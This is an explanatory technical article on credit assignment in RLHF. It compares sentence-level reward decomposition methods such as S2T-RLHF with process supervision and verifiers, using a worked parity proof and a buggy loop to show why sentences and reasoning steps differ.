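# Limits of sentence-level rewards for mathematical proof and code

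## Reward models, credit assignment and the claim about proofs and code

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of what the models write. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that chooses the next piece of text given the prompt and the text so far. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy, optimal control and recent machine learning. Developers usually fit a model of human preferences first, then train the policy to score well under it.

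### From preferences to a score

In the first stage, annotators, who may be people or other AI models, compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to give the chosen response the higher number.

Lambert derives the standard recipe from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is about 73%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than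 the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected response's score rises above the chosen one's.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so no value on the scale means "correct". A high score means that people would probably prefer this response to other responses to the same prompt, but people can prefer a proof that isn't valid.

In the second stage, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of R(x, y) − β·KL. Here R(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, KL measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, training takes the policy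 further and further from the text on which the reward model learned, and the reward model has to extrapolate there.

### One score for hundreds of tokens

The algorithm uses the *advantage*, which is how much better a response, or a part of it, did than expected, rather than the raw score. For a single token a after the text s, the textbook definition is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected reward given s and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after a is added. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(s) is the *prefix value*, the probability that a partial response, continued by the policy, ends in success. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely.

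Estimating each token's contribution to the reward is hard, and some popular algorithms avoid it. One is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Zhang (2026) describes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem. GRPO samples a group of *rollouts*, here complete responses by the policy to the same prompt, and computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward. If four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the successful one has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. GRPO then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in it. A comma in the successful response therefore gets the same credit as the decisive idea, and a sound opening in a failed response gets the same penalty as the mistake that made it fail.

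*Credit assignment* means working out which parts of a response deserve the reward or the blame for the result. It gets harder as responses get longer. Zhang estimates that a solution takes around 500 tokens for a grade-school maths problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. Responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, average about 23,000 tokens on one such competition.

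PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older algorithm behind much of RLHF, trains a second network to estimate V at each point in the text, so different tokens can in principle receive different advantages. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that these advantages often barely differ. When the only reward comes at the end, each token's advantage is roughly R(y) minus the estimate of V at that point. If those estimates are small compared with R(y), most tokens' advantages have the same sign. Chen and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that the estimates are this small, but they do not measure them.

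Models can still learn from a single score. Zhang calls uniform credit crude but judges that it works reasonably well when the task is one long piece of reasoning, because few decisions are critical. DeepSeek-R1 learned extended chains of reasoning from GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward on maths problems. Unclear credit adds noise and wastes samples, but finer feedback is worth the extra effort only if it works better than a single score.

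### Sentences, steps and verifiers

*Sentence-level reward decomposition* divides or models a response's reward so that each sentence gets its own share. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) note that a single token often carries too little meaning for anyone to grade, whereas people do grade essays piece by piece. Chen and colleagues argue that sentences also make the reward more stable, because preference data is noisy and concerns whole responses, so spreading it directly over tokens can amplify the noise. Their method, S2T-RLHF, splits the reward model's score among the sentences and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence. Both approaches are appealing largely because they need only the ordinary preference labels on whole responses.

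*Process supervision* means feedback on the individual steps of a solution. A *step* is one inference, calculation or program operation that a judge can assess given what came before it. A *process reward model* learns to score such steps, typically from labels of −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct at the end of each one. In Pan and colleagues' notation, the reward is zero at every token except the last token of each step. A process reward model scores each step using the preceding text, just as Qiu and colleagues' reward model scores each sentence. But the process reward model is trained on labels from a person or an automatic procedure that mark each step as right or wrong, while Qiu and colleagues' model is trained on people's preferences between whole responses.

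A *verifier* is a procedure that checks correctness, such as a test suite, an interpreter or a proof checker. A trained model that does the checking is called a *learned verifier*, and it can make mistakes. Verifiers usually supply an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the finished result, such as whether the answer is right, the program passes its tests or the checker accepts the proof. Training on outcome rewards needs no preference model, but it does not by itself solve credit assignment. A pass or fail is still one number for the whole response, and GRPO copies it to every token just as it would copy a preference score.

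### The claim and its standing

The claim about proofs and code appears in the limitations section of the S2T-RLHF paper, in an appendix. Chen and colleagues write that their hierarchy of sentences and tokens suits open-ended text that divides naturally into meaningful sentences. For tasks whose correctness depends on "tightly coupled symbolic reasoning", they warn that "sentence-level decomposition may not fully capture step-level dependencies or executable correctness". *Coupled steps* are steps whose correctness or usefulness depends on other steps, so one error can spoil the whole. The paper's two examples are mathematical proof generation and "code execution", which presumably means writing programs that behave correctly when run, since an interpreter needs no reward to execute code. Chen and colleagues suggest that process supervision or feedback from verifiers may be more appropriate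 for such tasks.

Chen and colleagues offer no result to support this caution. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested it on that dataset and four other sets of prompts about jailbreaks, toxicity and safety. With a larger reward model as judge, S2T-RLHF won more often than it lost against ordinary RLHF on all five, from 51.1% wins against 39.5% losses on HH-RLHF to 48.4% against 45.4% on a set of toxicity prompts. None of the paper's tasks involves writing a proof or a program. The caution also seems slightly at odds with the body of the paper, which describes the sentence shares as capturing the contributions of "reasoning steps or conversational units".

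The closest experimental evidence comes from a related method, and it suggests that scoring by sentence does not necessarily do badly on reasoning. Qiu and colleagues compared their sentence-level reward model with others trained on the same data, using RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Their model beat the response-level one by 2.7% on average, and its largest gain, more than 4% over the other models, was on reasoning tasks. But RewardBench only measures whether a model picks the better of two finished responses, and this model does so by combining its sentence scores into one weighted total. A reward model can rank two solutions correctly while misidentifying which line contains the error. The paper's reinforcement learning also did not involve mathematics or code, since it used prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

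### A five-line proof, and what the claim assumes

A small proof makes the worry concrete. The statement to prove is that if n is odd, 8 divides n² − 1.

- S1: Let n = 2k + 1.
- S2: Then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).
- S3: k(k + 1) is even.
- S4: So 8 divides 4k(k + 1), which is n² − 1.
- S5: The claim follows.

In a faulty version, S2 reads n² − 1 = 4k² + 2k and the other lines are unchanged. The equation fails for n = 3, where k = 1, because n² − 1 is 8 but 4k² + 2k is 6. S3 is still true because one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. S4 and the conclusion are also true, but S4 no longer follows from the earlier lines because nothing in the text connects 4k(k + 1) with n² − 1. The proof is therefore broken, even though four of its five lines would pass a fact-check.

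The warning from Chen and colleagues bundles together several premises, which could hold or fail separately:

1. Sentences are not steps. The proof above gives each step a sentence of its own, which is a courtesy to sentence-level methods. A writer could run S2, S3 and S4 together in one sentence, and a program has no sentences in the ordinary sense. Qiu and colleagues met the problem when they considered splitting text by punctuation: in maths and code a dot may belong to a decimal or a function call. They used a trained segmentation model instead.
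2. Correctness is joint. A proof with four good lines out of five is not four fifths of a proof.
3. Errors spread along dependencies. The slip in S2 undermines S4 and S5 but leaves S3 alone, although S3 comes later in the text.
4. A preference model does not certify correctness. It predicts which response a judge would pick, and a judge may pick the faulty proof for its tidy layout.
5. Better signals exist, in the form of process supervision or verifiers.

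Units, joint correctness and dependencies all concern how to divide a reward, while the reliability of the reward model concerns the total. If the reward model gives a faulty proof a high score, dividing that score differently will not correct the training. Ordinary RLHF with the same reward model goes wrong too, so this failure is not specific to sentence-level methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a separate limitation that decomposition redistributes the reward and cannot correct a mistaken or biased reward model.

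There is good reason to expect such mistakes. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, lists the conditions under which a single number can represent someone's preferences and explains how human feedback violates them. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the choice is complex (A over B, B over C, C over A), and have several dimensions that the score combines into one. Pan and colleagues add that reward scores can shift substantially when only the surface wording changes. They judge RLHF well suited to broad qualities such as helpfulness and ill suited to rigorous reasoning, whatever the size of the unit being rewarded.

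The premise that proofs and code have better signals than sentence-level rewards is a comparison, so it needs its own evidence. Qiu and colleagues prefer sentence-level rewards partly because step labels are hard to obtain. Someone has to annotate each step by hand, or a search procedure has to try many continuations, and for some tasks a correct step has no clear definition. Proofs and programs seem more favourable, because correctness is defined and machines can often check it. However, verifiers differ in whether they can locate the faulty line and whether passing them means the work is correct.

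## How a response's reward is divided among its sentences

Preference labels apply to whole responses, so a sentence-level method has to infer a score for each sentence. Qiu and colleagues train a new reward model that adds sentence scores into a total. S2T-RLHF, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps an existing reward model and deletes one word at a time from the response to find out which sentences affect the score.

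### Scoring prefixes and taking differences

In Qiu and colleagues' method, a segmentation model first cuts the response into sentences and puts a special marker after each. The reward model reads from left to right and outputs a score at every marker. Write Fᵢ for the score at the end of sentence i, and F₀ for the score of the prompt alone. A language model's internal state at any point reflects everything before it, so Fᵢ is a score for the first i sentences together. To isolate sentence i, Qiu and colleagues subtract:

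dᵢ = Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁

A sentence's reward is the change in score that comes with it, and it can be negative. The labels concern whole responses, so the model also needs a total, which is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

The weights come from an attention mechanism, the standard way language models compute how relevant one piece of text is to another. It computes a vector q from the full response and a vector kᵢ from the first i sentences, then makes wᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ). A sentence is meant to count for more when the text up to and including it is close in meaning to the full response. Training uses only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses.

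The method depends on those weights being unequal. Suppose every sentence in every response has the same weight w. The total is then

w[(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁)] = w(Fₙ − F₀).

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. F₀ depends only on the prompt, which both responses share, so it also cancels when they are compared. The comparison then depends only on the scores of the complete responses, as in an ordinary response-level reward model, and the training data no longer constrains the intermediate scores.

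If a three-sentence response has scores F₀ to F₃ of 0, 1, 0.5 and 2, its sentence rewards are the differences between consecutive scores, which are 1, −0.5 and 1.5. With every weight equal to 1, the rewards add up to 2 whatever the two middle scores are. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the weighted rewards add up to 0.8, and this total depends on the middle scores. Each intermediate score Fᵢ enters the total multiplied by wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁, so preference labels shape the score of a prefix only to the extent that neighbouring sentences have different weights. Even then, the labels constrain only the totals, and many different sets of sentence scores would fit the same preferences equally well.

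During reinforcement learning, each weighted sentence reward goes to the last token of its sentence. A token's advantage is the sum of these rewards from its own sentence to the end of the response, minus the KL penalty. In the example, the weighted rewards are 0.2, −0.15 and 0.75, so tokens in the three sentences get advantages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.75 before the KL penalty. Tokens in the second sentence, which lowered the score, get the smallest advantage, but it is still positive because the third sentence's reward outweighs the second's negative one.

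Qiu and colleagues trained the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. They tested the policy on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge model picks the better of two responses. It won 58.5% of comparisons against a policy trained with a response-level reward model and 53.4% against one trained with a token-level model. With AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, it won 51.4% and 62.8%, so most of the lead over response-level training disappears. A fairer test of dividing the reward among sentences uses the same sentence-level reward model but gives the total reward only at the end of the response. The policy trained with separate sentence rewards beat that version 55.8% of the time, or 53.4% with length control.

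It is less clear which parts of the design matter. A version without differences or learned weights scored 40.1%, below the response-level model's 44.0%. But in further runs without the special end marker, a plain average of prefix scores beat response-level training 57.6% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the full recipe, although the order reversed under length control.

### A reward model for finished responses, applied to unfinished ones

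Qiu and colleagues tested a baseline, Res2Sent, that uses an existing reward model instead of training a new one. They took a model trained on whole responses, computed its score at the start and end of each sentence, and used the difference as the sentence's reward.

The Res2Sent policy performed badly. The paper's own policy beat it 76.5% of the time, but beat the policy trained with a response-level model in the normal way only 58.5% of the time. Against a policy with no reinforcement learning, it won 79.1% of the time. Dividing the score this way seems to have lost most of what the training had gained. Length explains part of the gap, since the three win rates fall to 59.5%, 51.4% and 62.0% with length control, but their order stays the same.

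A possible reason is that the reward model was trained only on complete responses. Without attention weights, the sentence rewards from sentence i to the end add up to Fₙ − Fᵢ₋₁, which has the same form as a reward minus a prefix value. This difference would make a good advantage if the score of a prefix predicted the score of the finished response, but the model was not trained to make that prediction. Qiu and colleagues conclude from the resulting policies that such models make errors on incomplete text, but they do not measure the prefix scores themselves. In theory, subtracting a number that depends only on earlier text leaves the average update unchanged, so the bad scores probably did harm by adding noise to the updates.

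*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) also supports this. It tested reward models on several reasoning datasets and found that their scores depended heavily on whether the reasoning steps were complete, but changed fairly little when the question was left out. This is a particular problem in mathematics. The first two lines of the five-line proof about odd numbers are a good start, but they make a poor proof on their own, and a model that has learned to judge proofs has no reason to score them as a good start.

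### Deleting words and bargaining over shares

S2T-RLHF never scores a half-finished response. It makes small changes to the complete one, as follows.

1. **Delete.** For each sentence, make up to three variants of the response, each lacking one word of that sentence. Score each variant with the reward model. Record the drop in reward, ΔR, and the change δ in the sentence's embedding, the vector by which the language model represents it.
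2. **Fit.** Find an influence vector vᵢ for the sentence such that vᵢ·δ predicts ΔR. The fit minimises Σ(ΔR − vᵢ·δ)² + 0.001‖vᵢ‖² over the variants.
3. **Bargain.** Let Mᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ, which is large when two sentences influence the reward in similar ways. Look for positive numbers βᵢ such that uᵢβᵢ = 1 for every sentence, where uᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼβⱼ. To find them, repeatedly replace each βᵢ with the average of its old value and 1/uᵢ, raising any uᵢ below a tiny floor to that floor.
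4. **Normalise.** Give sentence i the share ωᵢ = uᵢ/Σⱼuⱼ of the response's reward. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
5. **Refine.** Within each sentence, a small network trained alongside the policy gives every token a fraction c of the sentence's share. The token's weight is w = ωᵢc.
6. **Scale.** Multiply the whole response's advantage A by (1 − m) + m·clip(w/w̄), where w̄ is the average token weight, m sets how strongly the division counts, and clip keeps the ratio within fixed bounds.

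The condition in the third step comes from Nash bargaining, a theory of how parties split a joint gain. Chen and colleagues use it because it gives a smooth, symmetric division, but they say other rules with those properties could replace it.

For example, suppose a response has two sentences whose influence vectors are perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1. Then M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The condition for the first sentence is 4β₁² = 1, so β₁ = ½ and u₁ = 2. For the second, β₂ = 1 and u₂ = 1. The shares are ⅔ and ⅓, in proportion to the vectors' lengths. If each sentence has ten equally weighted tokens and m is ½, an advantage of 0.6 for the response becomes 0.7 for tokens in the first sentence and 0.5 for tokens in the second. An advantage of −0.6 becomes −0.7 for tokens in the first and −0.5 for tokens in the second.

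Suppose that deleting words from the first sentence had raised the reward by the same amounts instead of lowering it. Every ΔR would change sign and v₁ would reverse direction, but its length would stay the same, and so would the sentence's share. In this example, the share measures how strongly a sentence affects the reward but not in which direction. Every token also keeps the sign of A, so when a faulty proof has a negative advantage, training makes even its correct lines less likely.

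Chen and colleagues blame the instability of ordinary RLHF partly on most tokens' advantages having the same sign, but their method keeps that common sign and varies only the sizes of the advantages. They do say that the response-level advantage still controls the direction. However, their theoretical argument treats the sentence rewards as separate local signals, which is not quite what the training code computes.

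The fit in the second step also uses very little data. The policy's token representations have 3,584 entries. If the sentence embeddings are the same size, the fit estimates a vector of that length from at most three observations, so the result depends heavily on the penalty term.

### What word deletion misses in a formula

When the spaCy language-processing library is available, S2T-RLHF deletes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In the second line of the five-line proof, "Then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1)," the only word that clearly qualifies is "Then". Digits, brackets and operators do not qualify, and whether n or k is tagged as a noun depends on the software. The same is true of the faulty version of the line, which has 4k² + 2k on the right-hand side.

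A line made up entirely of symbols could receive a smaller share. If a sentence has no valid deletion, the method sets its influence vector to zero. Its uᵢ is then at the floor and its share is practically zero, even when the sentence contains the algebra. Its tokens still receive the undivided (1 − m) part of the advantage.

Words that carry the logic are also at a disadvantage, because spaCy tags "not" as a particle, "if" as a conjunction and "every" as a determiner, and none of these is a candidate. This is odd, because Chen and colleagues list numerical values and logical operators among the tokens that carry the most meaning, and negations among those where an error can drastically change the meaning. They use these points to motivate the token network, which can give such tokens a large fraction of their sentence's share but cannot increase that share.

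Without spaCy, the method deletes any chunk of text between spaces. In the example, that might remove the equals sign, leaving something that isn't an equation. The reward model then scores a garbled line, and the score could change by much the same amount whether the original equation was right or wrong. In a program, deleting one name will often produce code that doesn't compile, whichever line had the bug. Swapping a correct formula for a similar-looking incorrect one would be more informative, though it would show only which errors the reward model detects.

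This matters little for a paragraph of advice, where the content words carry most of the meaning. The paper doesn't spell out a mechanism behind its caution about proofs and code, but this provides a concrete one.

### Why sentences and not tokens

The best argument for dividing reward by sentence rather than by token comes from how people compare responses. According to Chen and colleagues, raters ask whether a claim is correct, whether the response followed the instruction, or whether a refusal was appropriate. These questions can usually be answered for a sentence but rarely for a token. Chen and colleagues are also wary of spreading the labels over tokens because the labels are noisy. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy ceiling on older preference test sets at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree.

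Two token-level methods are the main alternatives. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced Attention Based Credit (ABC) in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. ABC divides the reward among tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the reward model's final layer, which adds almost no computation. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign, which Chan and colleagues list as a limitation.

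*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The method blanks out pieces of the response in different combinations, rescores each combination, and gives each piece the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the pieces could be added. Suppose sentence A alone scores 1, B alone scores 0, and both together score 3. A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so it gets 2. B gets the remaining 1. Unlike S2T-RLHF's shares, Shapley values can be negative. The method needs sensible scores for fragments, and Cao and colleagues warn that rewards that check only a final answer, as in mathematical reasoning, may not provide them.

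With GPT-4o-mini as judge, S2T-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF by 53.0% to 36.5%, ABC by 51.5% to 38.0%, and SCAR by 48.1% to 43.1%, with ties making up the rest. With a reward model as judge, it led SCAR by only 45.8% to 44.1%. Results against token-level methods were mixed on the other test sets, where S2T-RLHF lost to ABC on both sets of toxicity prompts and to SCAR on the jailbreak prompts. Cao and colleagues recommend sentences as SCAR's units for long responses, but Chen and colleagues describe the version they ran as token-level. A comparison with sentence-level SCAR would have been a better test of S2T-RLHF's particular way of dividing the reward.

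They argue for their method on two grounds, preference quality and stability. They compared ordinary RLHF with three forms of their method over three random seeds. The table gives the average step-to-step change in the training objective and the average KL divergence from the reference model, both multiplied by 1,000. "Early" means the first 1,000 steps and "late" means steps 5,000 to 6,000.

| How the reward is divided | Objective change, early | Objective change, late | KL, early | KL, late |
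|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided (ordinary RLHF) | 11.34 | 11.06 | 4.05 | 5.23 |
| Among sentences only | 1.32 | 8.70 | 3.72 | 6.19 |
| Among tokens only | 6.22 | 9.52 | 4.55 | 9.02 |
| Sentences, then tokens (S2T-RLHF) | 1.01 | 7.19 | 4.18 | 8.37 |

The early column is the strongest evidence for dividing the reward among sentences. Doing this alone removed almost 90% of the oscillation, compared with less than half for dividing it among tokens alone. Later, S2T-RLHF's advantage over ordinary RLHF falls to about a third. The spreads are also very large, with an early figure of 1.01 ± 12.99 for S2T-RLHF. S2T-RLHF is not consistently the steadiest on the paper's other measures. Its reward scores varied about twice as much as those of ordinary RLHF in both periods.

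In their stress tests, Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate from the usual 3 × 10⁻⁶ to as high as 1 × 10⁻⁵ and examined the first 500 updates. Models trained with token-only division drifted fastest from the reference model at every setting. In a run at the highest rate, the training reward under ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while the reward under S2T-RLHF did not. Chen and colleagues present this as an illustrative case, and it fits their account that token-level credit amplifies noise.

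Dividing a reward can also make training more stable. Chan and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews. At lengths of 140 to 160 tokens, ordinary RLHF often diverged from a good policy, while ABC stayed stable. A baseline that spread the reward evenly over all tokens was also stable, even though it adds no information about which tokens were good. Some of the benefit of dividing a reward evidently comes from giving it earlier, however uninformative the shares are.

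Chen and colleagues' ablations also complicate the case for dividing reward among sentences. Dividing it only among sentences won 48.5% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF and lost 39.1%. Giving every sentence an equal share and refining only by token won 51.4% and lost 38.8%. The full method won 53.3% and lost 38.3%. So the bargaining step added about two points to the win rate, though it did more for early stability. It also accounts for most of the added training time. A training step takes 21.18 seconds, compared with 11.67 for ordinary RLHF, an increase of 81.5%, and rescoring the responses with deleted words takes 8.81 seconds. ABC increases the time per step by 13.5% and SCAR by 131.2%.

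### The gain on reasoning tasks

Qiu and colleagues' reward model made its largest gain, over 4 points, on RewardBench's reasoning category, which is surprising if sentence-level rewards are poorly suited to proofs and code.

The category contains 1,431 pairs of solutions. In 447 of them, a correct solution to a maths problem is paired with a faulty one written by a model. The other 984 pair a correct program with a buggy version, in six programming languages. The maths pairs are given extra weight so that both subjects count equally. Lambert and colleagues note that the programs in a pair often differ by only one or two tokens, so a good score on code takes some precision. The result is evidence that a model can add up sentence scores and still tell good solutions from bad ones.

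A RewardBench score depends only on each response's total reward. Suppose two reward models both give a correct five-line proof one point per line, for a total of 5. For a version with an error in its second line, one model gives 1, −2, 1, 1, 1 and the other gives 1, 1, 1, 1, −2. Both totals are 2, so both models rank the pair correctly and receive the same score on it, but only the first penalizes the line with the error. In training, the second would penalize the conclusion, which is true. Chen and colleagues warn about this difference.

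The maths half of the category is also weak because people wrote its correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote its faulty ones, and human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, suggests that this difference in style may partly explain why accuracy there exceeds 95%. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test called RewardMATH. It pairs one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, with nine faulty ones, because a single wrong solution is too little to test robustness, according to the paper's project page. Most reward models score about 30% or less on it, according to *AceMath*. Part of that drop is due to the lower chance of guessing correctly, which is 10% on RewardMATH and 50% on RewardBench.

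The shortcut could matter more for a sentence-level model than for others. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports the RewardMATH team's concern that RewardBench's correct maths solutions consistently have fewer steps than the incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues' attention weights add up to roughly 1 over a response. If the weights were nearly equal, the response's reward would be about (Fₙ − F₀)/n, so if two solutions had the same positive gain, the one with fewer sentences would score higher. Nobody has tested whether this contributed to the 4 points. On AlpacaEval, the policy's lead over response-level training shrank under length control, which suggests that it wrote longer answers and is some evidence against a strong bias towards brevity.

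The paper's one sample program illustrates that a preferred answer can be incorrect. The task was to write a C++ function that converts Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting such as headings and bold type, into HTML. The policy trained on sentence rewards wrote a function that puts a paragraph tag at each end of the text and converts nothing inside it. Qiu and colleagues call this a "concise and functional solution". It was arguably still the best of the three responses, since the response-level policy's function returned the text unchanged and the token-level policy's was broken.

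Better tests exist for both problems. *RM-Bench* (2024) checks its maths solutions against known answers and its programs with unit tests, and the two responses in each comparison are close in length. In the plainest style, correct maths solutions average 319 tokens and incorrect ones 321. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes two tests for locating errors. In ProcessBench, the task is to find the earliest mistake in a solution to a competition-level problem, while PRMBench has 80,000 step labels on more than 6,000 problems. Qiu and colleagues' sentence scores could easily be tested on either once someone had matched the sentences to the labelled steps.

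## Sentences and reasoning steps are different units

Matching sentences to labelled steps is difficult because steps are harder to identify. A reader can usually tell where a sentence begins and ends without following the argument. Finding a step requires understanding which claims follow from which, because a judge has to assess the step given its premises.

How much fits into a step also depends on who is judging. Line S2 of the five-line proof goes from n = 2k + 1 to n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). A mathematician would accept this as one step, but a pupil may need three: expand the square, cancel the 1s, and take out the factor 4k. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a step.

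### Where they come apart

Suppose a writer states the faulty version of the proof in one sentence: "Since n = 2k + 1, n² − 1 equals 4k² + 2k, and k(k + 1) is even, so 8 divides n² − 1." This sentence contains three inferences. The algebra is wrong, the remark about k(k + 1) is right, and the conclusion is true but doesn't follow. A single negative score for the sentence would penalize the correct remark along with the mistake.

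A single inference can also span several sentences, as in "Every multiple of 4 is even. 12 is a multiple of 4. So 12 is even." A judge can fact-check the first two sentences, but there is no reasoning to assess until the third.

Case splits are worse for sentence-level rewards, because the error can be a missing case. To show that k(k + 1) is even, a proof might read: "If k is even, the product is even. If k is odd, k + 1 is even, so the product is even. Either way, the product is even." Without the middle sentence, every remaining sentence is still true, but the proof no longer covers odd k. To notice the gap, a judge has to check that the cases together cover every possibility.

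In mathematical writing, a sentence often introduces an equation on its own line. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a model's solution in which "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" is one paragraph and the equation is the next. A judge given only the first paragraph has nothing to mark, because the claim is in the equation.

Programs stretch the definition of a step further. This one is meant to add up a list of numbers:

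```
i = 0
total = 0
while i <= len(a):
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Positions in a Python list run from 0 to len(a) − 1, so the last pass tries to read an element that doesn't exist and the program crashes. It isn't obvious which line is wrong, because the programmer could either change `<=` to `<` or start i at 1 and read `a[i - 1]`. Whether the exit condition is correct depends on the body below it, which in a longer loop may end dozens of lines later. A judge who sees only what came before the condition can't assess it, so the smallest unit worth judging is the whole loop. *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics for Large-Language-Model Code Completion* (2025) calls such a block a "semantically complete unit".

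Chen and colleagues treat sentences as the "atomic units" of credit. They argue that sentences play complementary roles, and that dividing the reward fairly keeps an essential sentence from getting less credit than a longer or more striking one. This is reasonable for a paragraph of advice, where each role tends to have its own sentence, but in a proof or program a single role may take up half a sentence or five lines.

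### Rules, newlines and headings

The simplest way to split text into sentences is by punctuation. Requiring a space after the full stop keeps decimals and method calls such as `names.sort()` whole, but the rule still splits after "e.g." and after the number in "1. Let n be odd."

*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to reason about images, describes simple rules as the most common way to split reasoning into steps in work on process rewards. A new step starts at each newline, or after sentence-ending punctuation and a space. *PDCR* uses such a rule because it is simple and allows a fair comparison with an earlier method. One of its sample steps is "Substituting these into the formula for the average value, we get:", with no formula attached.

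A learned segmenter handles awkward punctuation better. Qiu and colleagues used a small language model called SaT (Segment any Text) and compared versions with one, three and nine layers. The one-layer version led to the worst policy, which they attribute to poor segmentation. The nine-layer version beat the three-layer one by only 0.06% and added 19.7% to the training time, so they kept three layers.

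Boundaries evidently matter, though a modest segmenter seems to be enough. But Qiu and colleagues measured this on AlpacaEval's general prompts, so their results are weak evidence about proofs and programs. Even a perfect sentence segmenter would return the one-line proof above as a single unit.

Blank lines are the usual proxy for step boundaries in mathematics. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this proxy on the grounds that PRM800K, a large dataset of human step labels, used steps on separate lines, and that its annotations suggest such breaks often fall between subgoals. It also concedes that researchers have done little to validate any method of dividing reasoning into steps. Xiong and colleagues found that blank lines often separate an explanation from its equation. They also observed that for most current open models that reason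 at length before answering, splitting at blank lines produces more than 150 steps of only about 30 tokens each.

Some researchers modify the rule. *ATTNPO* (2026) starts a new segment at phrases such as "First" only when they follow a blank line. It starts one at phrases such as "Wait" wherever they appear, because they often introduce redundant checking, and it merges a segment that opens with "Therefore" into the one before it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) largely ignores meaning and cuts after a fixed number of tokens, extending each piece to the next newline. Both methods aim to shorten a model's reasoning, so a misplaced boundary probably does less harm than it would in a method that checks whether each step is correct.

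Another option is to make the model mark its own steps. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) prompts for numbered "Step" headings because ordinary reasoning often lacks clear breaks. When a model doesn't use them, the method falls back on headings such as "Analysis" or "Calculation", mainly for Google's Gemma models. *TRACES* warns that prompting for markers adds tokens and can introduce mistakes, because models haven't been trained to produce them. Training them to do so takes an extra stage, which Yoon and colleagues deliberately avoid. Even when the headings appear, they may not match the actual steps in the reasoning.

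### Cutting where the model is uncertain

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy −Σ p log p measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is 0 when one token is certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. Entropy-based segmentation relies on the idea that the start of a new thought is harder to predict than the middle of a phrase.

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) start a new segment wherever the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. Their reward model scores each segment, averages the scores to rate the response, and learns from ordinary preferences between whole responses. During reinforcement learning, they spread each segment's reward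 evenly over its tokens. Thresholds from 1.75 to 2.25 worked well and gave segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens. A threshold of 1.5 gave shorter segments and a weaker policy.

They trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model with rewards for four different units. The table gives percentage win rates on two sets of general instructions, judged by GPT-4-class models, and the average length of the AlpacaEval 2.0 responses.

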